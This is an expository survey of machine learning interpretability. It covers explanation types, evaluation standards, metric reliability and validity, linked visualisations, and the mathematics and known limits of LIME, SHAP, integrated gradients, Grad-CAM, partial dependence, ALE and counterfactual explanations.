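# Explanations, interpretability metrics and visualisation for inspecting machine learning data and models

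## What is explained, what is scored and what is drawn

A machine learning model is a program that learns from examples how to turn an input into an output. A bank may train one on past loans to predict who will repay, and a hospital may train one on past patients to predict who is in danger. A model can hold millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them why a particular applicant was refused. Researchers have therefore developed *explanation methods*, procedures that produce an account of why a model gave an output or of what some part of it does. The field is called interpretability or explainable AI (XAI). Engineers use its methods to look for faults in a model or its data, and specialists such as doctors use them to help decide whether to act on an output.

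Some models need no explanation, either because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of sorting letters by postal code. They argue that explanation is needed when people cannot fully specify what they want from a model, so that no test of accuracy can check for it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, cites a model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was true in the data because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could wait, those patients would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

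Discussions of how to inspect machine learning data and models often fail to distinguish between the explanation, the number that rates it and the picture that shows it. The three are easy to tell apart in *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026), which applies a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to a well-known dataset of German credit applicants. Some of the paper's explanations are if-then rules read off the trees. Others are *attributions*, scores for how much each *input feature* (one piece of what the model receives, such as an applicant's age) contributed to one output. A *heatmap* shows attributions as colour. The one in *XALIGN* is a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each range of its values, coloured red where the values push towards the chosen class and blue where they push away. Other heatmaps lie over a photograph or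 a text, and those over images are also called saliency maps.

An *interpretability metric* is a number meant to express how good an explanation is or how understandable a model is. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues don't compute one for the agreement between rules and attributions, but leave the user to judge that agreement by eye.

An explanation, a metric or a picture can fail even when the other two are sound. In the XALIGN grid, for instance, a larger square means that more rules mention a range of values. Its designers warn that a large square does not necessarily mean a large effect on the prediction, because the count ignores how many cases pass through those rules. A hasty reader can therefore misread the picture even though the counts are correct.

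### Local or global, built in or added afterwards

A *local* explanation gives the reasons for one decision, such as why a bank rejected a loan application. A *global* explanation describes patterns that hold in general; Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of the key features governing how galaxies form. They expect people to need local explanations to justify a single decision, and global ones for science or for detecting bias. A saliency map is a local explanation, so local that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map, as Lipton points out.

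Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models are readable by design. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, describe several, among them the falling rule list, a series of if-then rules that a doctor applies in order, with the patient's risk going down at each step. Another is the generalised additive model, which has the form

g(y) = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₚ(xₚ).

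Here y is the prediction, g is a fixed rescaling, and each s is a curve showing how one input feature x changes the prediction. Since no feature's effect depends on another's, a reader can plot each curve separately. Caruana's group used such an additive model for pneumonia, with extra terms for pairs of features. This let them see the misleading pattern in the data and correct for it.

The alternative is to leave an opaque model as it is and explain it afterwards, or *post hoc*. LIME, a popular method, fits a small linear model to the large model's behaviour around a single case. Developers like post hoc explanation because it lets them keep the opaque model's accuracy, although Marcinkevičs and Vogt report the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's view that readable models may be just as accurate on many datasets. Because a post hoc explanation is separate from the model, it can describe the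 model incorrectly.

Names for this divide vary. Rudin calls readable models interpretable and reserves "explainable" for opaque models with explanations added. *GFGE* (2026) lists three usages in the literature: some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, others reverse the order, and many use the words interchangeably. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of the field, finds no consensus on what an explanation is, and no standard definition even for explanations in terms of input features. For example, LIME users have to choose how wide a neighbourhood around the case to examine, but it is unclear what aspect of the explanation that choice controls. Counterfactual explanations, by contrast, have an exact aim, which is to find the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction.

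### Lipton's objection

Lipton doubts that interpretability is one property. He divides transparency into three ideas. A model is *simulatable* if a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has its own meaning. It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it will reach a unique solution. Post hoc explanations, such as a sentence of justification or a list of similar cases, can be informative even if the model has none of these properties. People, for example, explain their decisions although nobody can inspect the workings of their brains.

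Under these distinctions, a linear model is not always more interpretable than a neural network, though many researchers rank them that way. A linear model with a huge number of inputs is harder to simulate than a compact network, and if it needs heavily engineered inputs to match the network's accuracy, it also loses decomposability. Even a short list of weights can be misleading. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also receives indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. He concludes that any claim about interpretability should first define the term. An "interpretability score" also needs a definition, because without one it is unclear what the score measures.

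### Experts, volunteers or computation alone

Doshi-Velez and Kim approach the problem from the side of testing, and sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests an explanation by having experts use it in the real task. If the explanation is meant for diagnosis, researchers have doctors diagnose with its help, then compare their performance with that of doctors who get explanations from another person. This kind of test gives the strongest evidence but costs the most.

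*Human-grounded* evaluation tests explanations on people but simplifies the task, so that volunteers without special training can take part. They may pick the better of two explanations. In *forward simulation*, they receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a counterfactual version, they must work out what change to the input would produce a different output.

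*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher computes a stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses or how deep a decision tree is. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in. They also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

Their main rule is that the test must match the claim. Researchers who claim that their method helps doctors should test it with doctors, or at least on a closely related task. Counting features is enough if they claim only to have found sparser models. To connect the levels, they also proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Researchers could use it to learn which stand-ins predict success on which tasks, but it would be expensive to fill because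 each cell would need its own experiment in a real application. Metrics, by contrast, are plentiful, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, found more than 400 in 362 sources. Many were near-duplicates, and the review condensed them into 41, leaving out four that it judged conceptually flawed or unrelated to any property an explanation should have.

### What a score should measure

The disagreement about what explanation metrics are for matters more than the choice among them. One camp wants them to measure *faithfulness*, which is how closely an explanation matches what drives the model's output. Some papers call this correctness or fidelity. The argument for it is strong, because an unfaithful explanation describes something other than the model. But faithfulness is hard to check because, as the survey *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations* points out, post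 hoc explanations have no known truth to compare with. Faithfulness is also not enough, since a printout of every number in a network would be perfectly faithful but useless to read. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues add that an explanation can be faithful to a flawed model, which is a drawback for someone who wants sound advice but is what someone looking for flaws needs.

Other researchers would score a person's understanding. The survey separates subjective measures of this, such as trust and preference, from objective ones, such as task time and performance. Lipton is wary of subjective measures because developers who tune explanations until people are happy with them may end up with explanations that are plausible but misleading. He compares these to colleges' claims that admissions decisions reflect "leadership" or "originality", which often disguise discrimination. Forward simulation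 is a stricter test because participants predict the model's output, and each prediction either matches it or does not. It still needs a comparison group without explanations, because people may guess the output from their own knowledge of the subject.

A more recent answer is that an explanation should lead to predictions that come true and repairs that work. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want to judge interpretability by how far its findings enable concrete decisions and interventions outside the research field. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretations must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Isabelle Lee and Fazl Barez co-wrote both papers, so the two are not independent.

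Falsifiability matters for repairing models. The claim that an internal unit causes an error is falsifiable if an engineer can alter the unit and see whether the error goes away. Lee and colleagues cite a model that assesses knee X-rays using medical concepts chosen by experts. Its performance improved significantly when experts could correct it on those concepts. In other cases, altering one unit may disturb several behaviours, or work on one input but fail on a similar one. Several units may also appear to control the same behaviour, so that nobody can say which is the cause.

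Reproducibility matters when a model's output looks fine but its reasoning may be flawed. For example, a model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender, and it writes *el doctor*. It may have chosen the masculine because of the profession. Lee and colleagues imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and a neuron that is active whenever the model writes *el*. "The neuron detects doctors" and "the neuron detects men" fit those data equally well, but only the first would mean that the model is biased. A reliable interpretation also has to hold for other sentences, such as ones about men in other jobs.

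Prediction goes further, because the researcher states in advance what the model will do in untested conditions. For example, someone who saw that the model's internal representations of gender and profession were entangled could write test sentences about female doctors before any user met the error. Lee and colleagues concede that their translation example needs this last step, because both interpretations of the neuron may count as reproducible, and only testing their different predictions on new sentences can show which one justifies a repair.

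They grade four families of methods against these standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active patterns, or *learned features*, out of many thousands) | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models (the kind used for the knee X-rays) | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention (weights that show which words a model draws on) | No | No | No |
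| Probing (small classifiers that read a property off the internal activity) | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No row has three passes. Lee and colleagues assigned the grades by judgement, not by experiment, so the grades reflect their argument more than the methods' performance. Still, this standard looks like the most useful of the three for finding faults, because it ties the explanation to something that can visibly fail. Its weakness is that a repair can work even when the stated reason for it was wrong.

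### Reliability and validity

Whatever a score is meant to track, it has to be reliable and valid. It is *reliable* if repeated measurements of the same thing give consistent results. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms and then 74 when the same person steps on it twice within a minute is not reliable. A score is *valid* if it measures what its user claims it measures. Even a scale that shows 70 every time is not a valid measure of fitness, because a muscular person and an unfit one can weigh the same.

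Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply these ideas from the social sciences to computed measures. They caution that a reading may change even when the measure is reliable, because the thing measured has changed, as when somebody diets between two weighings. A fair check on the reliability of an explanation score therefore holds the model and the data fixed.

Validity is harder to establish, because nobody can observe interpretability directly and compare a score with it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises the kinds of evidence that Jacobs and Wallach distinguish. The weakest is face validity, which means that the results look plausible. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that much of the field relied on it. Convergent validity means that a score agrees with other measures of the same property. Discriminant validity means that the score does not vary with something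 else, such as the length of an explanation. Predictive validity means that the score predicts an outcome people care about, which for inspection would be whether engineers with the higher-scoring explanation find more of the faults.

### Overview, filter, detail

A reader can follow a single explanation without a picture, but needs one to make sense of ten thousand loan decisions, each with its own local explanation. *The Eyes Have It* (Shneiderman, 1996) gives designers a routine for such cases: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". Shneiderman drew it from his design experience rather than an experiment, and printed the line ten times in a row, once for each project in which he had found himself rediscovering it.

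For the loans, the overview might be a *projection map*, a flat scatter plot that keeps similar applicants close together as far as possible, with the model's mistakes in a different colour. If the mistakes cluster in one corner, the analyst can zoom in and filter out everyone over 25. This leaves a *slice*, a subset that shares a property and can be examined on its own. Clicking on an applicant brings up the attributions and the original record. Shneiderman wanted filters to redraw the screen in under a tenth of a second, and thought browsing through details should become easy once a few dozen items remained. His list of tasks also includes viewing relationships between items, keeping a history so that users can retrace their steps, and extracting a subset. Extraction matters because somebody has to be able to take a slice of bad records away to correct it.

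A static chart can supply little more than the overview. *Coordinated views* are several linked pictures of the same data, where selecting items in one changes the others. With *brushing*, the analyst can draw a box around the crowded corner of the map, and a bar chart of ages next to it highlights the same applicants. Roberts (2007), in *State of the Art*, describes the premise behind such systems, that people understand data better when they can interact with it and see it in more than one form. He also warns that users who open a new window for every change can easily become overwhelmed.

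North and Shneiderman (2000), in *Snap-together visualization*, tested how much of the benefit of linked displays comes from the link itself. Eighteen students and staff members answered questions about census figures for 45 American states, using each of three displays: one long scrolling report, the same report beside a list of state names, and the same pair with a link, so that clicking a name scrolled the report to that state. They answered about 30 to 80 per cent faster with the linked display than with the report alone. The unlinked list helped just as much when it contained the answer, as with counting the states that begin with M. For most questions that needed the figures, it gave no measurable gain, and people tended to ignore it. So a second view helps far less without the link, at least for looking things up. However, every question in the test had an answer in the report, and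 a person searching a model for faults does not know beforehand what to look up.

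## Mathematical evidence: what explanation methods compute and what is proved about them

Bar charts of attributions look much the same across methods, but the bars can mean different things. In LIME, a bar is a weight in a small linear model. In SHAP, it is a feature's average contribution over every order in which the features could enter the calculation. Anyone using such a chart to look for faults needs to know which calculation produced it, because researchers have proved that some common ways of reading these charts are wrong.

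### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain one prediction of any model without looking inside it. The method starts by splitting the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It then takes four steps:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the input by deleting random words or greying out random patches.
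2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, so that copies close to the original count for more.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from which parts are present, using no more than a set number of parts.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here f is the model under inspection, x is the original input and z is an altered copy of x. z′ is the same copy written as a list of ones and zeros, with one for each part that is present and zero for each part that is absent. D is the distance between x and z, and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

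For text, the usual picture is a bar chart of the chosen words, coloured by the class each word supports. For a photograph, it is the photograph with the supporting patches visible and the rest grey. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on unseen posts. The chart for one post showed weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset.

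The chart does not show how well the linear model fits. If the model being explained is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no set of bars can be faithful to it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. The bars also cannot express anything outside the chosen parts. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro reacts to the tone of the whole image, which greying out patches will not reveal. Finally, the copies are random, so a second run can produce different bars. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts this sampling among the sources of uncertainty in LIME, but a plain bar chart does not show it.

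### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP is based on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who may do better together than apart. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the input features as the players. The winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

Suppose a loan model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay. For one applicant it outputs 0.3 with neither feature known, 0.5 with income alone, 0.4 with debt alone and 0.9 with both. How much each feature adds depends on which comes first:

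| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Debt first | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 0.60, the difference between 0.3 and 0.9, and are usually shown as a chart with one bar of 0.35 and one of 0.25. The chart doesn't show that the features interact. Income alone adds 0.2 and debt alone adds 0.1. The other 0.30 appears only when the model has both, and the averaging splits it equally between them. A second model that output 0.3, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.9 in the same four situations would have identical bars but no interaction. Without the income figure, the first model's output would drop by 0.5 and the second's by 0.35.

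With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when it has only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

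Much of the method's appeal comes from a proof that no other division satisfies four conditions, or *axioms*:

- *Efficiency*, also called completeness: the attributions add up to the whole difference, 0.60 in the example.
- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get the same attribution.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- *Additivity*, often called linearity: if a game is the sum of two games, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two.

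The loan example, which is the sum of three simpler games, shows how the proof works. The first game has value 0.2 whenever income is present, the second has value 0.1 whenever debt is present, and the third has value 0.3 only when both are. Debt never adds anything in the first game, so it must get zero and income must get the whole 0.2. By the same reasoning, debt gets the whole 0.1 in the second. The two features are interchangeable in the third, so each gets 0.15. By additivity, the totals must be 0.35 for income and 0.25 for debt. Every model's output breaks up into simple games of this kind, so the result holds in general.

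Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different set of axioms. One of theirs is *consistency*: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its attribution must not fall. They show that LIME with its usual weights breaks consistency, completeness or both. They also found the weights that repair it. If the altered copy z′ keeps |z′| of the d features, its weight should be

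(d − 1) / [ C(d, |z′|) · |z′| · (d − |z′|) ],

where C(d, |z′|) is the number of ways of choosing that many features. With these weights, a LIME-style regression over all possible copies returns the Shapley values exactly. Twenty features already have more than a million subsets, so KernelSHAP, the version built on this regression, fits only a sample of them. For models made of decision trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP avoids the enumeration and gives exact values quickly.

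The proof that Shapley values are unique relies most on additivity, which is also the hardest axiom to justify. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the sum of two games has no natural meaning in model explanation. They quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. In their example, a model multiplies independent features whose averages are all zero, and every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its own value. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5.

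Two theorems show further consequences of the axioms. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) considers which order of adding features raises the score fastest. With three or more features, an adversary can alter the game so that every Shapley value stays the same but the best order moves from one group of orders to another. The paper identifies linearity as the cause, because it gives too many different games the same values. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that if a model has several outputs, the axioms force a separate calculation for each. For example, attributions for the chance of default and for the size of the loss cannot depend on each other.

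### Integrated gradients

Neural networks allow a more direct approach, because software can calculate the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as one input feature changes. But a gradient only describes how the output changes close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input feature, x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature is the only reason the output is 1.

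Their solution, *integrated gradients*, starts from a neutral input called the baseline, often a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input, adding up gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here F is the network, x is the input, x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line are enough. In the one-feature example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the feature the full attribution of 1.

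Integrated gradients also satisfies a set of axioms. Completeness, linearity and dummy are much the same as for Shapley values. *Sensitivity* requires that if the input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. *Implementation invariance* requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their internals differ. Several older methods fail this requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from economics to state that only methods which add up gradients along a path from baseline to input satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together. They then prove that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike.

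This uniqueness holds only if the method uses a single path. Shapley values, which average over many paths, satisfy the same axioms and can give a different answer. Sundararajan and colleagues show this for a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because the smaller number sets the output at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the inputs, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) offers other sets of axioms that lead to integrated gradients, but Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reply that each such proof fixes the class of methods and the path beforehand.

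The usual pixel heatmap does not show the baseline, although the attributions depend on it because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ′. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even if the model recognised the object by a black shape. Sarpong and Commey give a smaller example, a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. A baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature ½, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both results are correct because they compare the input with different baselines.

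### Grad-CAM

Pixel-by-pixel heatmaps are often speckled, and some look nearly the same whichever class they explain. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with larger regions instead. Their method applies to convolutional networks, image models whose internal layers consist of small maps. Each map records where in the image some pattern occurs. For a class such as "tiger cat", Grad-CAM takes the last layer of maps and computes

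αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), and then L = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ).

Here y is the network's score for the class, Aₖ(i, j) is one cell of map k, and Z is the number of cells. The weight αₖ is the average gradient over the map, a rough measure of how much that pattern matters for the class. The method adds up the maps with these weights, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph and overlays it in colour.

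The glow looks more precise than it is. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, L is a 14-by-14 grid, so the picture is made from only 196 numbers, and its smooth edges come from the enlargement. Because ReLU removes negative values, a region that counted against the class looks the same as one that made no difference. The glow also shows only where the evidence was, so, as Selvaraju and colleagues remark, a glow over a cat doesn't explain why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They multiply the glow by a finer gradient picture to bring out details such as stripes and pointed ears.

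### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM all explain one output at a time. A *partial dependence plot* draws a curve for one feature over the whole dataset. To find the height of the curve at an income of 30,000, an analyst sets everybody's income to 30,000, leaves their other features alone, runs the model on all of them and averages the outputs. For two features,

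PD(x₁) = E[f(x₁, X₂)],

where E stands for the average over the values of X₂ in the data.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, uses 200 data points close to the line x₁ = x₂ to show what goes wrong when features are correlated. To find the curve at x₁ = 0.3, the calculation pairs 0.3 with every value of x₂ in the data, including values that never occur alongside it. A flexible model had no such pairs in its training data and may output anything for them. An older alternative, the *marginal plot*, averages only over cases with x₁ near 0.3. This avoids these pairs but mixes the effects of the two features. If the model adds the two features, the marginal plot of x₁ rises twice as steeply as it should, because x₂ rises along with x₁.

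Apley's *accumulated local effects* (ALE) plot averages changes in the output instead of the output itself:

ALE(x₁) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x₁ | X₁ = z] dz − constant.

In practice, the software cuts the range of the feature into intervals. For every case in an interval, it computes how much the output changes when the feature moves from one end of the interval to the other. It averages these changes within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right. The model only receives inputs close to real ones, and since the other features stay fixed during each move, the curve doesn't include their effects. In the example where the model adds two nearly equal features, the ALE curve has the correct slope.

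A single curve can still hide a feature's effect when that effect differs between people. Suppose a model's output is the product of two independent features, and the second is +1 for half the people and −1 for the rest. The partial dependence and ALE curves for the first feature are both flat, although everybody's output depends on it. To see this dependence, the analyst would have to draw a separate line for each person or an ALE plot for the pair of features.

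### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation consists of a changed input instead of scores: had the applicant's debt been 2,000 lower, the bank would have approved the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) finds such inputs by minimising

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), with d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

Here x′ is the changed input and y′ is the output the person wants. The first term penalises missing that output, and the second penalises moving far from the original x. The procedure raises λ and solves the problem again until the output is close enough to y′. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of feature k, measures how widely that feature varies in the data, so the distance penalises a given change less in a feature that varies more. It also favours solutions that change only a few features.

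The result usually appears as a sentence, or as a table with the original and changed values side by side. Searches from different random starting points find different counterfactuals, and the paper recommends offering several. A reader who sees only one may think it is the only way to get a different decision. The method also does not account for cause and effect. It holds every other feature constant, but an applicant who moves to a better-paid job, for example, will also have spent less time with their employer.

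If a counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race. For an auditor, the most important limit is that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the decision was independent of race. The 2017 paper describes a classifier whose counterfactuals changed race for black people but not for white people, so an auditor who checked only white people's explanations would have missed the dependence.

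A counterfactual can be checked by running the model on the changed input to see whether its output changes. This is an advantage over local linear models such as LIME's, which, according to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, can give widely varying estimates of importance even for a model with one variable. For photographs, however, the nearest input with a different label often looks identical to the original, because tiny changes to many pixels can be enough to make the model misclassify the image. A counterfactual therefore has to be realistic as well as close to the original.

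### Correlated features and what Shapley values are for

Correlation also causes trouble for SHAP, because v(S) requires the model's output when some features are missing, and most models cannot run without them. Kumar and colleagues compare two ways of filling in the missing values. The *conditional* version averages over the values that usually accompany the known features. The *interventional* version draws the missing values from the data regardless of the known ones. SHAP's original definition is conditional, but KernelSHAP assumes features are independent and so computes the interventional version.

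With the conditional version, attributions depend on how many columns carry the same information. Suppose the bank in the loan example records both annual income and monthly income, which is always a twelfth of the annual figure. The applicant, the model and its outputs stay the same. But debt now comes after at least one income column in four of the six possible orders of the three columns, and an income column adds nothing once the other is present. Debt rises from 0.25 to 0.30 and each income column gets 0.15, so debt replaces income as the longest bar. Kumar and colleagues, who give the general formula, worry about the effect on fairness audits. If one column is a protected attribute and another matches it perfectly, an auditor who counts them as two features will get different results from one who counts them as a single feature, even though the model is the same.

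The interventional version has the same weakness as partial dependence. Kumar and colleagues imagine a model trained on two features and their product. Computing attributions combines the two features with products that do not match them, so the result depends on how the model behaves on impossible inputs. They cite work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved well on the unrealistic inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations looked fair.

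*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between the interventional and conditional versions depends on the application. The interventional version describes the model, so it suits someone who wants to know which columns the model uses. The conditional version describes relationships in the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) reports that the conditional version identified more of the true underlying variables in a study of gene expression in blood cancer. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that importance measures of the two kinds often give drastically different results when features are highly correlated.

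Kumar and colleagues also ask how people could use Shapley values. One possible use is to explain why the model output f(x) and not something else, but the values compare f(x) with the average output, which the model may not produce for any possible person. Another use is to help people get a better outcome. To show the problem with this, they give the one-feature model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. A person at x = 1 gets an output of 2 against an average of 0, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. That person might conclude that raising x would raise the output further, but 2 is the maximum and any change in x lowers it.

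The last use they consider is checking whether a model is acceptable. Data scientists often misread SHAP plots, and even a correct reading doesn't directly reveal problems such as a processing error in a column or the model's reliance on an accidental correlation. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents regression models built so that their SHAP scores mislead about which features matter. These examples show that such errors are possible, but not how often they occur with trained models.

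### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such failures are general. They consider a user who tries to use one feature's attribution to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the input, such as whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases, or whether the output depends on the feature at all.

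Two numbers measure the user's success. *Sensitivity* is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and *specificity* is the chance of not reporting it when the model lacks it. Both refer to the least favourable model, so a good score means that the user can rely on the test for every model under consideration. Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each. Random guessing can trade one number for the other, but they always add up to 1. The theorem states that with certain attribution methods the user can do no better:

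specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The theorem has three assumptions. First, the method must be complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Second, the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Third, the class of possible models must include ones that combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this third condition, but linear models do not, and attributions do reveal the behaviour of linear models.

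A model with one feature illustrates the idea of the proof. If its output is 0.9 at the input and averages 0.3 over the baseline, completeness requires an attribution of 0.6. If the model stays the same near the input but its output is raised further away until the average is also 0.9, the attribution falls to zero, even though the model reacts to small changes in the feature exactly as before. Changing the output away from the input can also give equal attributions to a model that rises near the input and one that falls there, so a user who sees only the attribution cannot tell the two models apart.

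Bilodeau and colleagues proved that having both completeness and linearity doesn't make an attribution informative about nearby behaviour. Some later papers misdescribe this result as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients have both.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied random functions and trained networks. For the simple family of curves f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the true direction at least a quarter of the time, given a suitable baseline. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and measured the networks' true behaviour by varying one feature around its real value and recording the outputs. SHAP and integrated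 gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, as might be expected of methods that describe the model's behaviour near the input. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

The results on tabular data are more informative than those on images, because the image experiments treated each pixel as a feature. A single pixel seldom changes a network's output much, and people read heatmaps by region, which these experiments did not test.

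Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead defining the question precisely and then running the model many times. Their example tests whether changing the pixels of a ten-pixel watermark by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent, for a model whose output never changes faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect the dependence over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features, so the method doesn't scale to whole photographs.

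### Different questions and different attributions

The natural defence of SHAP and integrated gradients is that they correctly divide up the difference between an output and a baseline, and were never meant to predict what happens when a feature changes. Before the theorem appeared, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* made a similar argument about the versions of SHAP. Sarpong and Commey apply it to attribution generally. They argue that when two methods disagree, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct, because each is designed to answer a different question. They want researchers to report the baseline and other assumptions with every heatmap.

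This defence is right about what the numbers mean, but it implies that attributions alone cannot answer most of the questions that matter for finding faults. For example, testing whether a model relies on a watermark means finding out what happens when the watermark changes, which is one of the tasks covered by the theorem. An attribution can still suggest what to test. In the newsgroup example, an engineer who sees a long bar for "Posting" can delete the word and run the classifier again. The second run provides the evidence, even if the bar was an unreliable guide.

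Another response is to change the axioms. The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues relies on completeness, which *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects, along with sensitivity, as too restrictive. The paper keeps linearity and starts from models so simple that their explanation is not in doubt, each with a constant output inside one region and zero outside. It then computes the attributions of a complicated model by adding those of its simple pieces. Dropping completeness removes one assumption of the impossibility theorem, but it doesn't by itself show that the new attributions help anyone find a fault.

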